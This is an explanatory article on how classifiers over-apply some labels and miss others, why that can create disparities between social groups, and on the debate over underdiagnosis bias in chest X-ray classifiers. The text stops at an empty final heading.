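# Uneven errors across labels in classifiers: when false positives on one label and false negatives on another discriminate

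## Labels, groups and the two kinds of error

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases, such as people, images or pieces of text, into categories called labels. A label might be "pneumonia" for a chest X-ray, "hate speech" for a comment or "high risk" for a defendant. Developers usually train the program on past cases whose labels they already have, then run it on new ones. It can make two kinds of error on a label. A false positive is a case that receives the label but should not have, and a false negative is a case that should have received it but did not.

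Classifiers with several labels rarely spread these mistakes evenly. A classifier may apply one label too often and miss another most of the time. A marked difference between labels in how often, or in which direction, a classifier errs can be described as a "label-level disparity", though the literature has no settled name for it. Such a disparity need not wrong anyone, as when an app calls every small white flower a daisy. It becomes a problem when the mistakes fall more heavily on one social group than on another, and research on fair classifiers has been slow to study this problem in systems with many labels. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, point out that most of the field has assumed a yes-or-no outcome and just two groups, largely because the mathematics is simpler.

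### Classifiers, thresholds and rates

A multi-class classifier gives each case exactly one of several labels, as a triage program does when it marks a patient "routine", "urgent" or "emergency". A multi-label classifier decides yes or no for each label separately, so one X-ray can get both "pneumonia" and "fracture", or no label.

Both kinds typically give each case a score between 0 and 1 for each label, and developers often read this score as a probability. A multi-class classifier normally picks the label with the highest score. A multi-label classifier assigns every label whose score is above a threshold. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter marks both as spam, but with a threshold of 0.95, it marks only the first. Raising the threshold generally reduces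 false positives and increases false negatives.

Labels differ in how many cases could produce each kind of error, so error rates are easier to compare than raw counts. The false positive rate of a label is the share of cases without the label that wrongly receive it. If a spam filter diverts 2 of 100 legitimate emails, the rate is 2%. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the label that fail to receive it. If 30 of 100 spam emails reach the inbox, the rate is 30%.

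Precision, by contrast, is the share of cases given the label that truly have it. A classifier can have high precision and still be nearly useless, as Grazioso and colleagues show with a hypothetical model applied to 100 patients, 10 of whom are ill. The model finds one of the ten and raises no false alarms, so its precision is 100% and its false negative rate is 90%.

The base rate, or prevalence, of a label is the share of cases to which it truly applies, such as the 10% of those patients who are ill. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The spam filter, for example, diverts 2% of legitimate emails and misses 30% of spam. If 100 legitimate and 100 spam emails arrive, it diverts 72, of which 70 are spam, so its precision is 97%. If 10,000 legitimate emails arrive with the same 100 spam, it diverts 270, and its precision falls to 26% even though its error rates are the same.

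### A table of 1,000 cases

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true label, how often the classifier assigned each label. Here is an invented example for a multi-class classifier with three labels.

| True label | Given A | Given B | Given C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 570 | 10 | 20 | 600 |
| B | 90 | 200 | 10 | 300 |
| C | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 710 | 220 | 70 | 1,000 |

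The correct answers, on the diagonal, total 570 + 200 + 40 = 810, an accuracy of 81%. The error rates for A are calculated by merging B and C into "not A", a procedure known as one-versus-rest. Of the 400 cases that are not A, 140 received A, a false positive rate of 35%. Doing the same for each label gives a much worse picture than the overall accuracy.

| Label | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Precision |
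|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 35% (140 of 400) | 5% (30 of 600) | 80% |
| B | 30% | 3% (20 of 700) | 33% (100 of 300) | 91% |
| C | 10% | 3% (30 of 900) | 60% (60 of 100) | 57% |

The classifier over-applies A and misses most of C, but across all labels it makes as many false positives (140 + 20 + 30 = 190) as false negatives (30 + 100 + 60 = 190). These totals must match in a multi-class system because every error counts once as each kind. When a case that is truly C receives A, for example, the mistake is a false negative for C and a false positive for A.

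A multi-class classifier therefore cannot over-apply one label without under-applying another. In the example, the classifier assigned label A to 710 cases, 110 more than the 600 whose true label was A. It assigned B to 80 too few cases and C to 30 too few, also a total of 110.

The matching also explains why a summary figure can hide the pattern. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) restates the known result that if an evaluator pools the counts from all labels of a multi-class classifier before computing precision and recall (one minus the false negative rate), both equal accuracy. In the table, all three are 81%. Reporting pooled precision and recall therefore adds no information to accuracy, and none of the three shows that the classifier missed 60% of C cases.

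This rule does not apply to multi-label systems. Prati and Johari give an example with four cases, three labels and a threshold of 0.5 for every label.

| Case | True labels | Labels given | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | A, B | none | none |
| 2 | A, C | A | none | C |
| 3 | B | A, C | A, C | B |
| 4 | B | none | none | B |

There are two false positives and three false negatives. In case 4 every score fell below the threshold, so the classifier missed B and assigned no other label. A multi-label system can therefore over-apply all its labels at once, or miss all of them, so an auditor who finds that one label is over-applied cannot be certain about the errors on the others.

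In the example, the three cases that truly have B scored 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3 on that label, and the one case without B scored 0.1. A threshold of 0.15 for B would have classified all four correctly. No threshold can do the same for A, because the case that wrongly received A scored 0.8, higher than both cases that truly have it. Two labels can therefore have error rates that look equally bad but need different fixes.

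An ordinary confusion matrix does not fit a multi-label classifier, because a case may have several true labels or none. *MLMC* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing such classifiers, reports that experts had considered listing every combination of labels, or keeping only the most important label of each case. The experts' datasets averaged between 0.35 and 3.87 labels per case. With an average of 0.35, at least 65% of cases must have no label. The usual solution is a separate two-by-two table for each label.

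### From labels to groups

The table of 1,000 cases shows a label-level disparity, which is a difference in error rates between labels across everybody. A group disparity is a difference in error rates between social groups, on one label or over all labels. The table doesn't show which social groups the people belong to, so the group disparity could be large or zero.

Uneven errors across labels can lead to uneven errors across groups in three ways. Groups may differ in which labels truly apply to them, so that one group has more of the cases the classifier handles badly. The label may itself describe a group, such as a religion or an ethnicity, so that errors on the label affect that group. Or the classifier may make errors on the same label at different rates for different groups.

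The route through different label mixes is the easiest to overlook, because the classifier can treat like cases alike. Suppose the 1,000 people are split into two groups of 500. The first has 400 As, 75 Bs and 25 Cs, and the second has 200 As, 225 Bs and 75 Cs. In both groups, the classifier gets 5% of As, a third of Bs and 60% of Cs wrong. It then misjudges 60 people (12%) in the first group and 130 (26%) in the second, including 15 missed Cs in the first and 45 in the second. Yet it would pass equalized odds, a common fairness test that requires only that predictions for each true label be distributed alike in every group.

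Grazioso and colleagues derive the general relation as part of a proof. When a classifier treats each true label the same way across groups, the share of a group that receives a given label is an average of the rates at which the classifier assigns that label to members with each true label, weighted by how common each true label is in the group. Groups with different mixes of true labels will therefore usually receive a given label at different rates. Whether this is objectionable depends on why the mixes differ and on what the labels lead to.

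Mondal, Varmora and colleagues (2025) observe in *FairPO* that a multi-label system might do very well on common labels while consistently failing on rare but critical ones, which they consider especially serious when the labels correspond to protected groups. This concern motivates their training method, but they did not measure it. Their main result, on a collection of photographs called COCO, is for the least frequent fifth of the labels, grouped only by rarity. Concluding that errors on a rare label harm a group still requires evidence about that particular label.

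The standard example of a single label whose error rates differ by group comes from COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. *Case Study* (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. The false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the false negative rate was roughly twice as high for white defendants, although precision was similar for both. Error rates for the whole population would not have shown these differences. Suppose that each group contains 50 of the 100 true Cs in the table above. If the classifier misses 20 in one group and 40 in the other, the overall false negative rate of C is still 60%.

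### Burdens and benefits

Whether a group is worse off for suffering more errors depends on what the label does to the person who receives it. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing classifiers, offer the working rule that false positives matter most when the resulting action could hurt people, and false negatives when it mainly helps them. Grazioso and colleagues give two hypothetical cases that fit this rule. In the first, a court tool produces false positives for 10% of the people in one group who would not reoffend and 30% in another, which exposes the second group to three times the risk of unjust detention. In the second, a diagnostic model produces false negatives for 10% of the sick people in one group and 40% in another, so more of the second group's sick people go untreated.

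Which rule applies depends on how the prediction is used. Rodolfa and colleagues worked with the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office to predict who would return to the criminal justice system within six months, a target close to the one behind COMPAS. The office wanted to prepare social-service plans in advance for the 150 people at highest risk, as an alternative to ordinary prosecution. Being on the list was meant to be an advantage, so the concern was for people the model left off. The researchers state openly that they are assuming the extra attention helps, and they say that a working programme should test this regularly. If the assumption proved false, a "high risk" label would again be a burden, and the fairness analysis would have to be redone.

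The words "positive" and "negative" can mislead because their meaning depends on which outcome is treated as positive. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines early-warning systems that universities use to direct student support, and takes "successful" as the positive outcome. A false negative is then a successful student marked "at risk", who uses up an advising slot and may suffer some stigma. A false positive is a struggling student who gets no help because the system predicts success. If "at risk" were the positive outcome, the two names would swap, but the students' situations would be the same. Naming the label each time is safer, because a false positive on "successful" is a false negative on "at risk".

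A classifier can be equally accurate for every group and still discriminate. The lecture notes for *CS 294*, a course on fairness in machine learning, object that requiring equal accuracy lets a system make up for rejecting qualified women by accepting unqualified men. Grazioso and colleagues give a triage example where accuracy is 85% for every group. In one group, all the errors are routine patients marked "urgent", who face a needless referral. In another group, they are all emergency patients marked "routine". Triage allows only one label per patient, so each of those emergencies is both a false negative on "emergency" and a false positive on "routine". An auditor who checked only for false alarms would miss them.

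## Why a classifier over-applies one label and misses another

A triage tool that marks emergencies as "routine" may be unable to distinguish them from routine cases. Or it may distinguish them quite well but still label them "routine" because emergencies are rare. These faults need different fixes, and one classifier can have both.

### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose a classifier relies on a single cue, which appears in 90% of the cases that truly have a label and in 10% of the others. If 500 of 1,000 cases have the label, the cue appears in 450 of them and in 50 of the others, so 90% of the cases with the cue (450 of 500) have the label. If only 50 of the 1,000 cases have the label, the cue appears in 45 of them and in 95 of the others, so 32% of the cases with the cue (45 of 140) have the label.

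With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier assigns the common label whenever it finds the cue, and it errs 10% of the time in each direction. The evidence for the rare label is equally good, but the classifier never assigns it because even the best candidates score only 0.32. The classifier makes the opposite error with a very common label, assigning it too often.

| Base rate | Score with the cue | Score without the cue | False positive rate | False negative rate |
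|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.68 | 100% | 0% |

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the label given the cue equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the cue, which here is 90/10 = 9. The cue can lift a label's score above 0.5 only if the base rate is above 10%, where the odds are 1 to 9. If the base rate is above 90%, the score stays above 0.5 even when the cue is absent.

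The classifier is working as intended, because a threshold of 0.5 minimises the total number of errors. Never assigning the rare label produces 50 errors, while assigning it whenever the cue appears produces 100 (95 false positives and 5 misses). Minimising the total is sensible only if a miss is as harmful as a false positive.

Ahmad and Mehmood (2026), in *The Accuracy Paradox*, found almost exactly this pattern in a multi-label classifier that predicts which of six enzyme classes go with each of 14,096 chemical compounds. They measured the evidence for each label by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen compound with the label scores higher than one without it (0.5 is guessing). Transferases and ligases had nearly the same AUC, 0.581 and 0.586, but 80% of compounds had the transferase label and only 15% had the ligase label. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier assigned "transferase"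 to all but one compound and "ligase" to none. Isomerases were slightly rarer than ligases, but the classifier found 11% of them, probably because the evidence was better (an AUC of 0.69).

*MIRROR* (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy, 2026), a student project on chest X-rays, offers a similar comparison with stronger evidence. At a threshold of 0.5, its classifier never assigned 11 of its 14 labels to any of 12,000 test images. It distinguished fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart about equally well (AUCs of 0.827 and 0.830), but fluid appeared in 12% of the images and an enlarged heart in under 3%. The classifier found 14% of the fluid cases and none of the enlarged hearts. It distinguished "infiltration" much less well (0.660), but infiltration appeared in 17.5% of the images, and the classifier found 11% of those cases. The developers trained the model only briefly, on low-resolution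 images, so its error rates are no guide to X-ray classifiers in general.

The same arithmetic can produce a group disparity. Suppose a label has a base rate of 50% in one social group and 5% in another, and the classifier can infer a person's group from the input. If its scores reflect each group's base rate, then with a single threshold of 0.5 it finds 90% of the true cases in the first group and none in the second. If it can't tell the groups apart and they are equally large, everyone with the cue gets a score of 0.77, and the classifier finds 90% of the true cases in both.

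### Training that favours frequent labels

So far we have assumed that the classifier starts with an accurate measure of how informative its cue is. A real classifier has to learn this from examples, and rare labels provide few. Training adjusts the classifier step by step to reduce its loss, which measures how far its scores are from the correct labels and is usually averaged over all training examples. A label with 500 examples therefore contributes a hundred times as many corrections as a label with 5.

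Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition*, measured the effect of uneven label frequency using small photographs of 100 kinds of object. The most frequent kind had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. After standard training, accuracy was 66% on kinds with more than 100 training images and 10% on kinds with 20 or fewer. A loss that corrects for label frequency raised accuracy on the rare kinds to 20%. It reached 25% when the researchers then retrained only the final layer, which converts the network's internal features into a score for each label, on batches that sampled the labels evenly. Accuracy on the frequent kinds fell to 57%.

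The features did not change in that last step, so the network must already have contained some information about rare objects that its final layer was not using. But a gap of 32 percentage points remained. Twenty photographs may be too few to learn how objects of one kind vary, and reweighting cannot add the missing variation.

When a multi-class classifier misses a case of one label, it tends to give it a frequent label whose examples look similar. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives an example with 400 training images each of cats, dogs and automobiles, but 90 of trucks. The test set had 150 images of each.

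| True label | Given truck | Given automobile | Given dog | Given cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 13 | 103 | 13 | 21 |
| Automobile | 2 | 134 | 5 | 9 |
| Dog | 1 | 7 | 95 | 47 |
| Cat | 2 | 20 | 68 | 60 |

The classifier missed 91% of the trucks and wrongly assigned "automobile" to 29% of the images that showed something else. Trucks were as common as automobiles in the test set, so the base rate there can't explain the imbalance. But trucks made up only 7% of the training images, and a model's scores reflect the base rates in its training data. So when a label has few training examples, the model learns less about it and also starts from a low estimate of how likely it is.

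Multi-label training has the same weakness. *Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (2025) describes how frequent labels dominate the corrections and leave rare ones under-trained, and Mondal and colleagues warn that a single loss summed over all labels can hide this failure. Most labels also don't apply to most cases, so a typical label has far more negative examples than positive ones. The COCO photographs, which have 80 possible labels and an average of 2.9 per image, contain about 26 negative examples for every positive one. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Simple and Robust Loss Design for Multi-Label Learning with Missing Labels* that this imbalance makes models less likely to assign any label.

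### Missing annotations

When an image could have dozens of labels, annotators rarely check every one. Developers then have to decide how to treat the unmarked labels. They can't train on the positives alone, because a model that always answers "yes" would then look perfect. *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest and perhaps most common solution, which is to treat every unmarked label as absent. This puts false negatives into the training data, and the model learns to withhold labels from images that should have them.

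Suppose annotators mark a label on a random 40% of the images it applies to. A model that fits these annotations perfectly will give an obvious case a score of 0.4, since only 40% of such images are marked. With a threshold of 0.5, the model will never assign the label, even if it is common and easy to see.

Zhang and colleagues tested a similar situation by deleting positive labels from the COCO training images until 40% remained, then testing the model on fully labelled images. Mean average precision, which measures how well the scores rank the images without using a threshold, fell from 80.3 to 70.5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 74.9 to 45.8, averaged over labels at a threshold of 0.5. The ranking worsened much less than the decisions, as expected if the missing labels mainly lower scores. Early in training, the model still gave high scores to some objects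 whose labels had been deleted, but by the end it scored them much like absent objects.

In that experiment the deletions were random within each image. Real annotators probably overlook small or unremarkable objects more often than prominent ones, which would lower the scores of some labels much more than others. The omissions can also differ between social groups, which is a form of annotation shift. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of disease labels that are extracted less reliably from medical reports in some languages.

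### Context in place of the label

A classifier can use anything that predicts a label in its training data, including things that only tend to appear alongside what the label describes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training photographs show a boat, and water is visible in 90 of those and in 50 of the other 900. A classifier that responded only to water would label 940 photographs correctly, missing 10 boats and assigning "boat" to 50 pictures without one. On new photographs, it would assign "boat" to every beach scene with visible water and miss every boat in a boatyard with no water in view.

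Such a spurious cue produces false positives in the label's usual context and false negatives outside it. In text, a word that names a social group can be such a cue for the label "hate speech".

Ordinary testing gives little warning of bias in the training data. Jones and Glocker point out that a model with no errors on that data, or on test data from the same source, would still reproduce the bias. They also argue that people can't tell from the data alone whether a cue is spurious, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same observations. In one of their examples, race predicts disease in a medical dataset because patients of different races have unequal access to healthcare. Using race would improve predictions for similar patients, but someone still has to judge whether the classifier should use it and whether the connection will hold where the hospital deploys the system.

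How much a classifier can use group membership as a cue also depends on the input. When Jones and Glocker trained models to predict patients' sex from medical images, the average AUC was 0.64 on one set of retinal photographs and at least 0.98 on two sets of chest X-rays.

One label can also help predict another, but only if the two appear together more or less often than they would by chance. A large number of shared examples is not enough to show this. Ahmad and Mehmood cite 7,151 compounds that belong to both of the most common enzyme classes as a sign of strong co-occurrence, but the base rates of the two classes would produce about 7,535 such compounds if the classes were unrelated.

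### Labels that are hard to recognise

Equal numbers of training examples do not produce equal error rates. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that the paper treats as balanced. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly classified every test image in its best class but only 16% in its worst. The researchers also sorted the classes by accuracy and split them into thirds. A ResNet-50 they trained from scratch averaged 88.5% accuracy in the top third, 74.1% in the middle and 52.6% in the bottom. A stronger pre-trained model averaged 94.5%, 83.9% and 62.7%, so the gap between the top and bottom thirds shrank only from 36 points to 32.

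Chance accounts for part of these gaps. The usual ImageNet test set has only 50 images per class, so even if every class were equally hard, the third of classes with the highest measured accuracy would score about 14 points above the third with the lowest. Most of the observed gap therefore probably reflects real differences between classes.

Zhu and colleagues found that the network's internal features vary more among images of a hard class than among images of an easy one. They attribute the problem to these features rather than to the final layer, where the weights for different classes were similar in size. Two methods designed for unequal label frequencies lowered accuracy on the hardest third of classes by 0.2 and 0.3 points compared with ordinary training, while their own margin regularization raised it by 3.2 points. Correcting for frequency did help considerably with the scarce labels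 that Terven and colleagues studied.

*Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) reports a correlation above 0.9 between a class's error rate and the number of hard examples it contains, even in balanced data. This correlation describes the pattern more than it explains it, since "hard" generally means hard for a model. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) traces a more informative idea to earlier work. A class can be imbalanced internally, with examples that fall into clusters of different sizes, and the small clusters are harder for models to learn. If a small cluster consists of people from one social group, a dataset with equal numbers of examples per label can still produce a group disparity on that label.

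Labels that resemble each other tend to have both false positives and false negatives. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* that confusion between two classes is often about equally likely in both directions. The counts in the four-label example are fairly close, with 68 cats called dogs and 47 dogs called cats.

Robustness, meaning how much someone could alter an input before the classifier's answer changed, is separate from accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) calculated a guaranteed minimum robustness for each class in 22 models trained to resist deliberate alterations. "Cat" had the lowest average in 13 of the 17 models for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and "dog" had the lowest in the other four. In one model the scores were 0.22 for cats and 0.65 for automobiles.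 Two of the five ImageNet models had a class that scored 0.000. The researchers suggest that the images explain the pattern, because it recurs across training methods. But all 17 models used the same ten classes, so the finding may not extend to other collections.

The two properties overlap because a misclassified image counts as zero in the robustness score. A low score for cats can mean that the model often misclassifies them, or that it classifies them correctly by a narrow margin. Shah and colleagues also report that more robust models have larger gaps between classes, but this depends on the measure. The gap between the best and worst class tends to grow as scores rise, but on their Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score, the most robust CIFAR-10 model was the most equal of the 17.

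### Telling the causes apart

The quickest check is to move the threshold for one label and watch both error rates. In the example at the start of this section, lowering the rare label's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces its false negative rate from 100% to 10% but raises its false positive rate to 10%. If the cue were present in 60% of true cases and 40% of others, the best compromise would be a false negative rate and a false positive rate of 40% each. Any other threshold would give the label to everybody or nobody.

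We can use AUC to estimate roughly how much a new threshold could help. The last column of this table gives the estimated error rate at the threshold where false positives and false negatives are equally frequent, assuming that scores for cases with and without the label follow bell curves of equal width.

| Label | AUC | False negative rate at 0.5 | Estimated error rate in each direction at a balanced threshold |
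|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy) | 0.83 | 100% | 25% |
| Lung nodule (Nagarajan and Venkatapathy) | 0.64 | 100% | 40% |
| Ligase (Ahmad and Mehmood) | 0.59 | 100% | 44% |

The threshold is the main problem only for the enlarged-heart label, although all three labels look the same at a threshold of 0.5. Ahmad and Mehmood recommend a separate threshold for each enzyme class, but for ligases that would mostly replace misses with false alarms.

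Missing annotations can look like a low base rate, since both lower the scores while largely preserving their order. To distinguish them, an auditor needs a sample that someone has checked for every label. Without one, the test data may have the same omissions as the training data, in which case the classifier's correct answers will count as false positives.

When a classifier relies on a spurious cue, it is useful to compare cases in and out of the usual context, such as boats on land and water without boats. Changing the threshold won't help much, because the classifier scores empty water higher than a boat on land.

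In a multi-class system, a confusion matrix helps distinguish errors caused by scarce training data from errors caused by resemblance between classes. The classifier labeled 103 trucks as automobiles but only 2 automobiles as trucks, which suggests that trucks were scarce in the training data. It mistook cats for dogs and dogs for cats, which suggests resemblance. Both causes can affect the same pair of labels. Resemblance probably explains why the classifier labeled most of the missed trucks as automobiles rather than cats or dogs, and scarcity explains why it labeled so few automobiles as trucks.

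## False "no finding" results in chest X-ray classifiers

The large public collections of chest X-rays have a dozen or more labels for what an image may show, such as "pneumonia", "fracture" and "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs). Several of these disease labels can apply to the same patient, but another label, "no finding", applies only when none of them does.

When a classifier gives "no finding" to a patient with pneumonia, it makes a false positive on that label and usually a false negative on "pneumonia", though a multi-label classifier could assign both. The reassuring label harms this patient, because a hospital that acts on it will delay treatment or offer none. The risk is greater if no radiologist checks the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that AI report "normal" chest X-rays in the United Kingdom without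 a human reader unless a clinician asks for one. The country has a 30% shortfall in radiologists, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

### The 2021 study of underdiagnosis

Much of the research on this error responds to Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They defined underdiagnosis as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. A group's underdiagnosis rate is its false positive rate on "no finding", the share of its disease-labeled X-rays that the classifier marks "no finding". They considered underdiagnosis worse than mistaking one disease for another, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a clinician who may correct it.

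The researchers trained a standard image network on each of three collections and on all three pooled. They repeated the training five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. They gave the network only the images and used the same threshold for every patient, chosen to balance precision against recall.

| Collection | Hospital | Images | Sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate | Age group with the highest rate |
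|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 371,858 | Women | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Stanford Hospital | 223,648 | Women | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda | 112,120 | Men | Over 80 |
| Pooled | All three | 707,626 | Women | 0–20 |

The pooled images come from about 160,000 patients, more than the paper's total of 129,819, which leaves out the NIH patients. Only the Boston data included race and insurance. In those data, the rate of false "no finding" results was higher for Black and Hispanic patients and for those on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of the affected groups. For example, Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women. The hospital had recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so these results may not apply to people with milder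 illness.

Some of the gaps were small. The supplement to *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the study by Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, describes the women's rate in CheXpert as only slightly higher than the men's. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) reports the same measure for newer models. In CheXpert, the rate for patients under 40 was 14 to 17 percentage points higher than for the largest age group, depending on the model. The rate for Black patients was about 10 points higher than for white patients, and the gap between the sexes was close to zero.

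The NIH collection was the exception in 2021, with men and the oldest patients faring worst. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues point out that the NIH hospital admits only people with illnesses its institutes are studying, and that the collection shares only seven disease labels with the other two, so "no finding" rules out different diseases. Patients over 80 also account for only 1% of the NIH images, which suggests about 64 in the test set. Of the test images from that age group, 37 were labelled "no finding", so the group's underdiagnosis rate may be based on fewer than 30 X-rays. When Askari and Golnari analysed the NIH data, men were no longer the exception, and the rate in their models was 1 to 4 points higher for women.

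Groups with higher false positive rates on "no finding" (underdiagnosis) tended to have lower false negative rates (overdiagnosis). The researchers argued that this pattern was consistent only with selective underdiagnosis, because both rates would have risen if the classifier had simply been less reliable for these groups.

That conclusion is too strong. Suppose a classifier's "no finding" scores are higher for both sick and healthy members of one group. At a shared threshold, more of its sick members will wrongly receive the label and fewer of its healthy members will wrongly miss it, even if the classifier distinguishes sick from healthy as well in this group as in others. This inverse pattern in the two error rates is good evidence against pure noise, but it doesn't show what raised the scores.

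The groups ranked differently when Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues calculated how often patients who received "no finding" were ill. This rate was lower for women than for men, and lower for younger patients than for older ones. The age difference arises because a larger share of the younger patients are healthy. In the following invented example, the younger group has twice the underdiagnosis rate of the older group, but its "no finding" results are more often correct.

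| | Older group | Younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly "no finding" | 90 | 210 |
| Ill patients given "no finding" | 91 of 910 (10%) | 158 of 790 (20%) |
| Healthy patients given "no finding" | 45 of 90 | 147 of 210 |
| Share of "no finding" results that are wrong | 67% (91 of 136) | 52% (158 of 305) |

### Three kinds of dataset shift

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argue in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that the study could not show whether the classifiers were unfair, because at least three differences between groups might have produced the gaps. They do not claim that the classifiers were fair.

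Population shift is a difference in who the patients are. For example, most patients in these collections are white, and the groups differ in age. Prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is. Annotation shift is a difference in how the same evidence was labelled, as when doctors overlook a disease more often in one group and those patients are recorded as healthy.

Under population or prevalence shift, an image that shows pneumonia is still labeled "pneumonia" whoever the patient is. Bernhardt and colleagues note that these shifts move a group's true and false positive rates together, the pattern the 2021 study found, and that developers can correct for them by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds. Annotation shift is harder to correct because the same image pattern has different labels in different groups. Relabeling the images is the most effective remedy, and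 perhaps the only one.

Their main evidence for prevalence shift is how often "no finding" applies to women in CheXpert.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Women under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

Because of such differences, Bernhardt and colleagues expected a single threshold to produce unequal error rates, and they link this to the increase in false positives among young patients.

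The mix of diseases in a group also affects its false positive rate for "no finding", because that rate combines all diseases. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that underdiagnosed patients were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have a pleural effusion. Suppose a classifier gives "no finding" to 5% of patients with an effusion and 25% of those with a lesion, regardless of group. If 80% of the ill patients in one group have an effusion and 20% have a lesion, the group's underdiagnosis rate is 9%. If the split in another group is even, its rate is 15%, and the gap comes entirely from the classifier's uneven errors across labels.

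Differences between diseases can be much larger than this. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, tested classifiers on a version of the Boston data with 40 labels. With standard training, the classifier missed 86% of cases on the 13 rarest labels. It missed 91% for the sex with more misses and 96% for the race group with the most. It missed most patients with a rare finding, whatever their group.

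Bernhardt and colleagues also object to the test labels. The researchers they criticise had split each collection at random, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. If doctors recorded 20 of a group's 100 pneumonia patients as healthy, a classifier that copies their mistakes appears perfect, while one that recognises all 100 appears to make 20 errors.

This argument explains why the test could mislead, but it does not explain the pattern the researchers found. The 20 apparent errors would be false negatives on "no finding", so a fair classifier would seem to overdiagnose the neglected group. In the 2021 study, however, the underserved groups had less overdiagnosis than others.

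Random mistakes in the labels could produce that pattern. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, and Bernhardt and colleagues cite a comparison with radiologists' own annotations in which the software's F1 score on "no finding" was only 0.76. Suppose the software wrongly records 20% of healthy patients as ill and 3% of ill patients as healthy, in every group alike. A classifier that is always right would then seem to make these errors on "no finding":

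| | 10% of the group healthy | 20% of the group healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent false positive rate | 2.2% (20 of 893) | 4.9% (40 of 816) |
| Apparent false negative rate | 25% (27 of 107) | 13% (24 of 184) |

The healthier group appears to have more underdiagnosis and less overdiagnosis, although neither the software nor the classifier treats it differently. But the false positive rates differ by less than 3 points, so noise of this size would explain only a small part of the 10-to-17-point gaps that Askari and Golnari measured. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) also concludes that label noise is probably not a major cause, because radiologists disagreed with one another about equally often in every subgroup. This evidence is weaker, since radiologists who make the same mistakes will agree, and the software can misread a report that they all accept.

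### The reply and what survives

The original researchers published a reply. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news item in the trade magazine The Pathologist, that they accepted several of the points, including prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "no finding" label. But they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such systems.

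They had conceded part of this in the original paper, warning that their labels came from clinical records and might already contain the bias they were looking for. They had also argued that base rates do not excuse the gap. If a classifier misses more disease in one group because disease is rarer there, the ill members of that group are still at a disadvantage.

That argument holds, and so does the basic observation. With one threshold for all patients, these classifiers gave "no finding" to a larger share of the recorded disease cases in some groups than in others, and Askari and Golnari again found gaps for young and Black patients with different models. The claim that the classifiers amplify doctors' bias does not hold as originally stated, because it requires knowing that doctors at these hospitals had overlooked disease more often in these groups, and the study had no independent record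 of who was ill.

The high base rate of "no finding" among younger Black women could arise because they are healthier than other patients when they have an X-ray, or because doctors overlook more of their illnesses. In either case, the classifier learns to assign them "no finding" more readily. Jones and Glocker add another possibility, which they call a presentation disparity. If referral policies differ between places, some patients have a scan at an earlier stage of their disease, when there is less to see.

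### A comparison with radiologists

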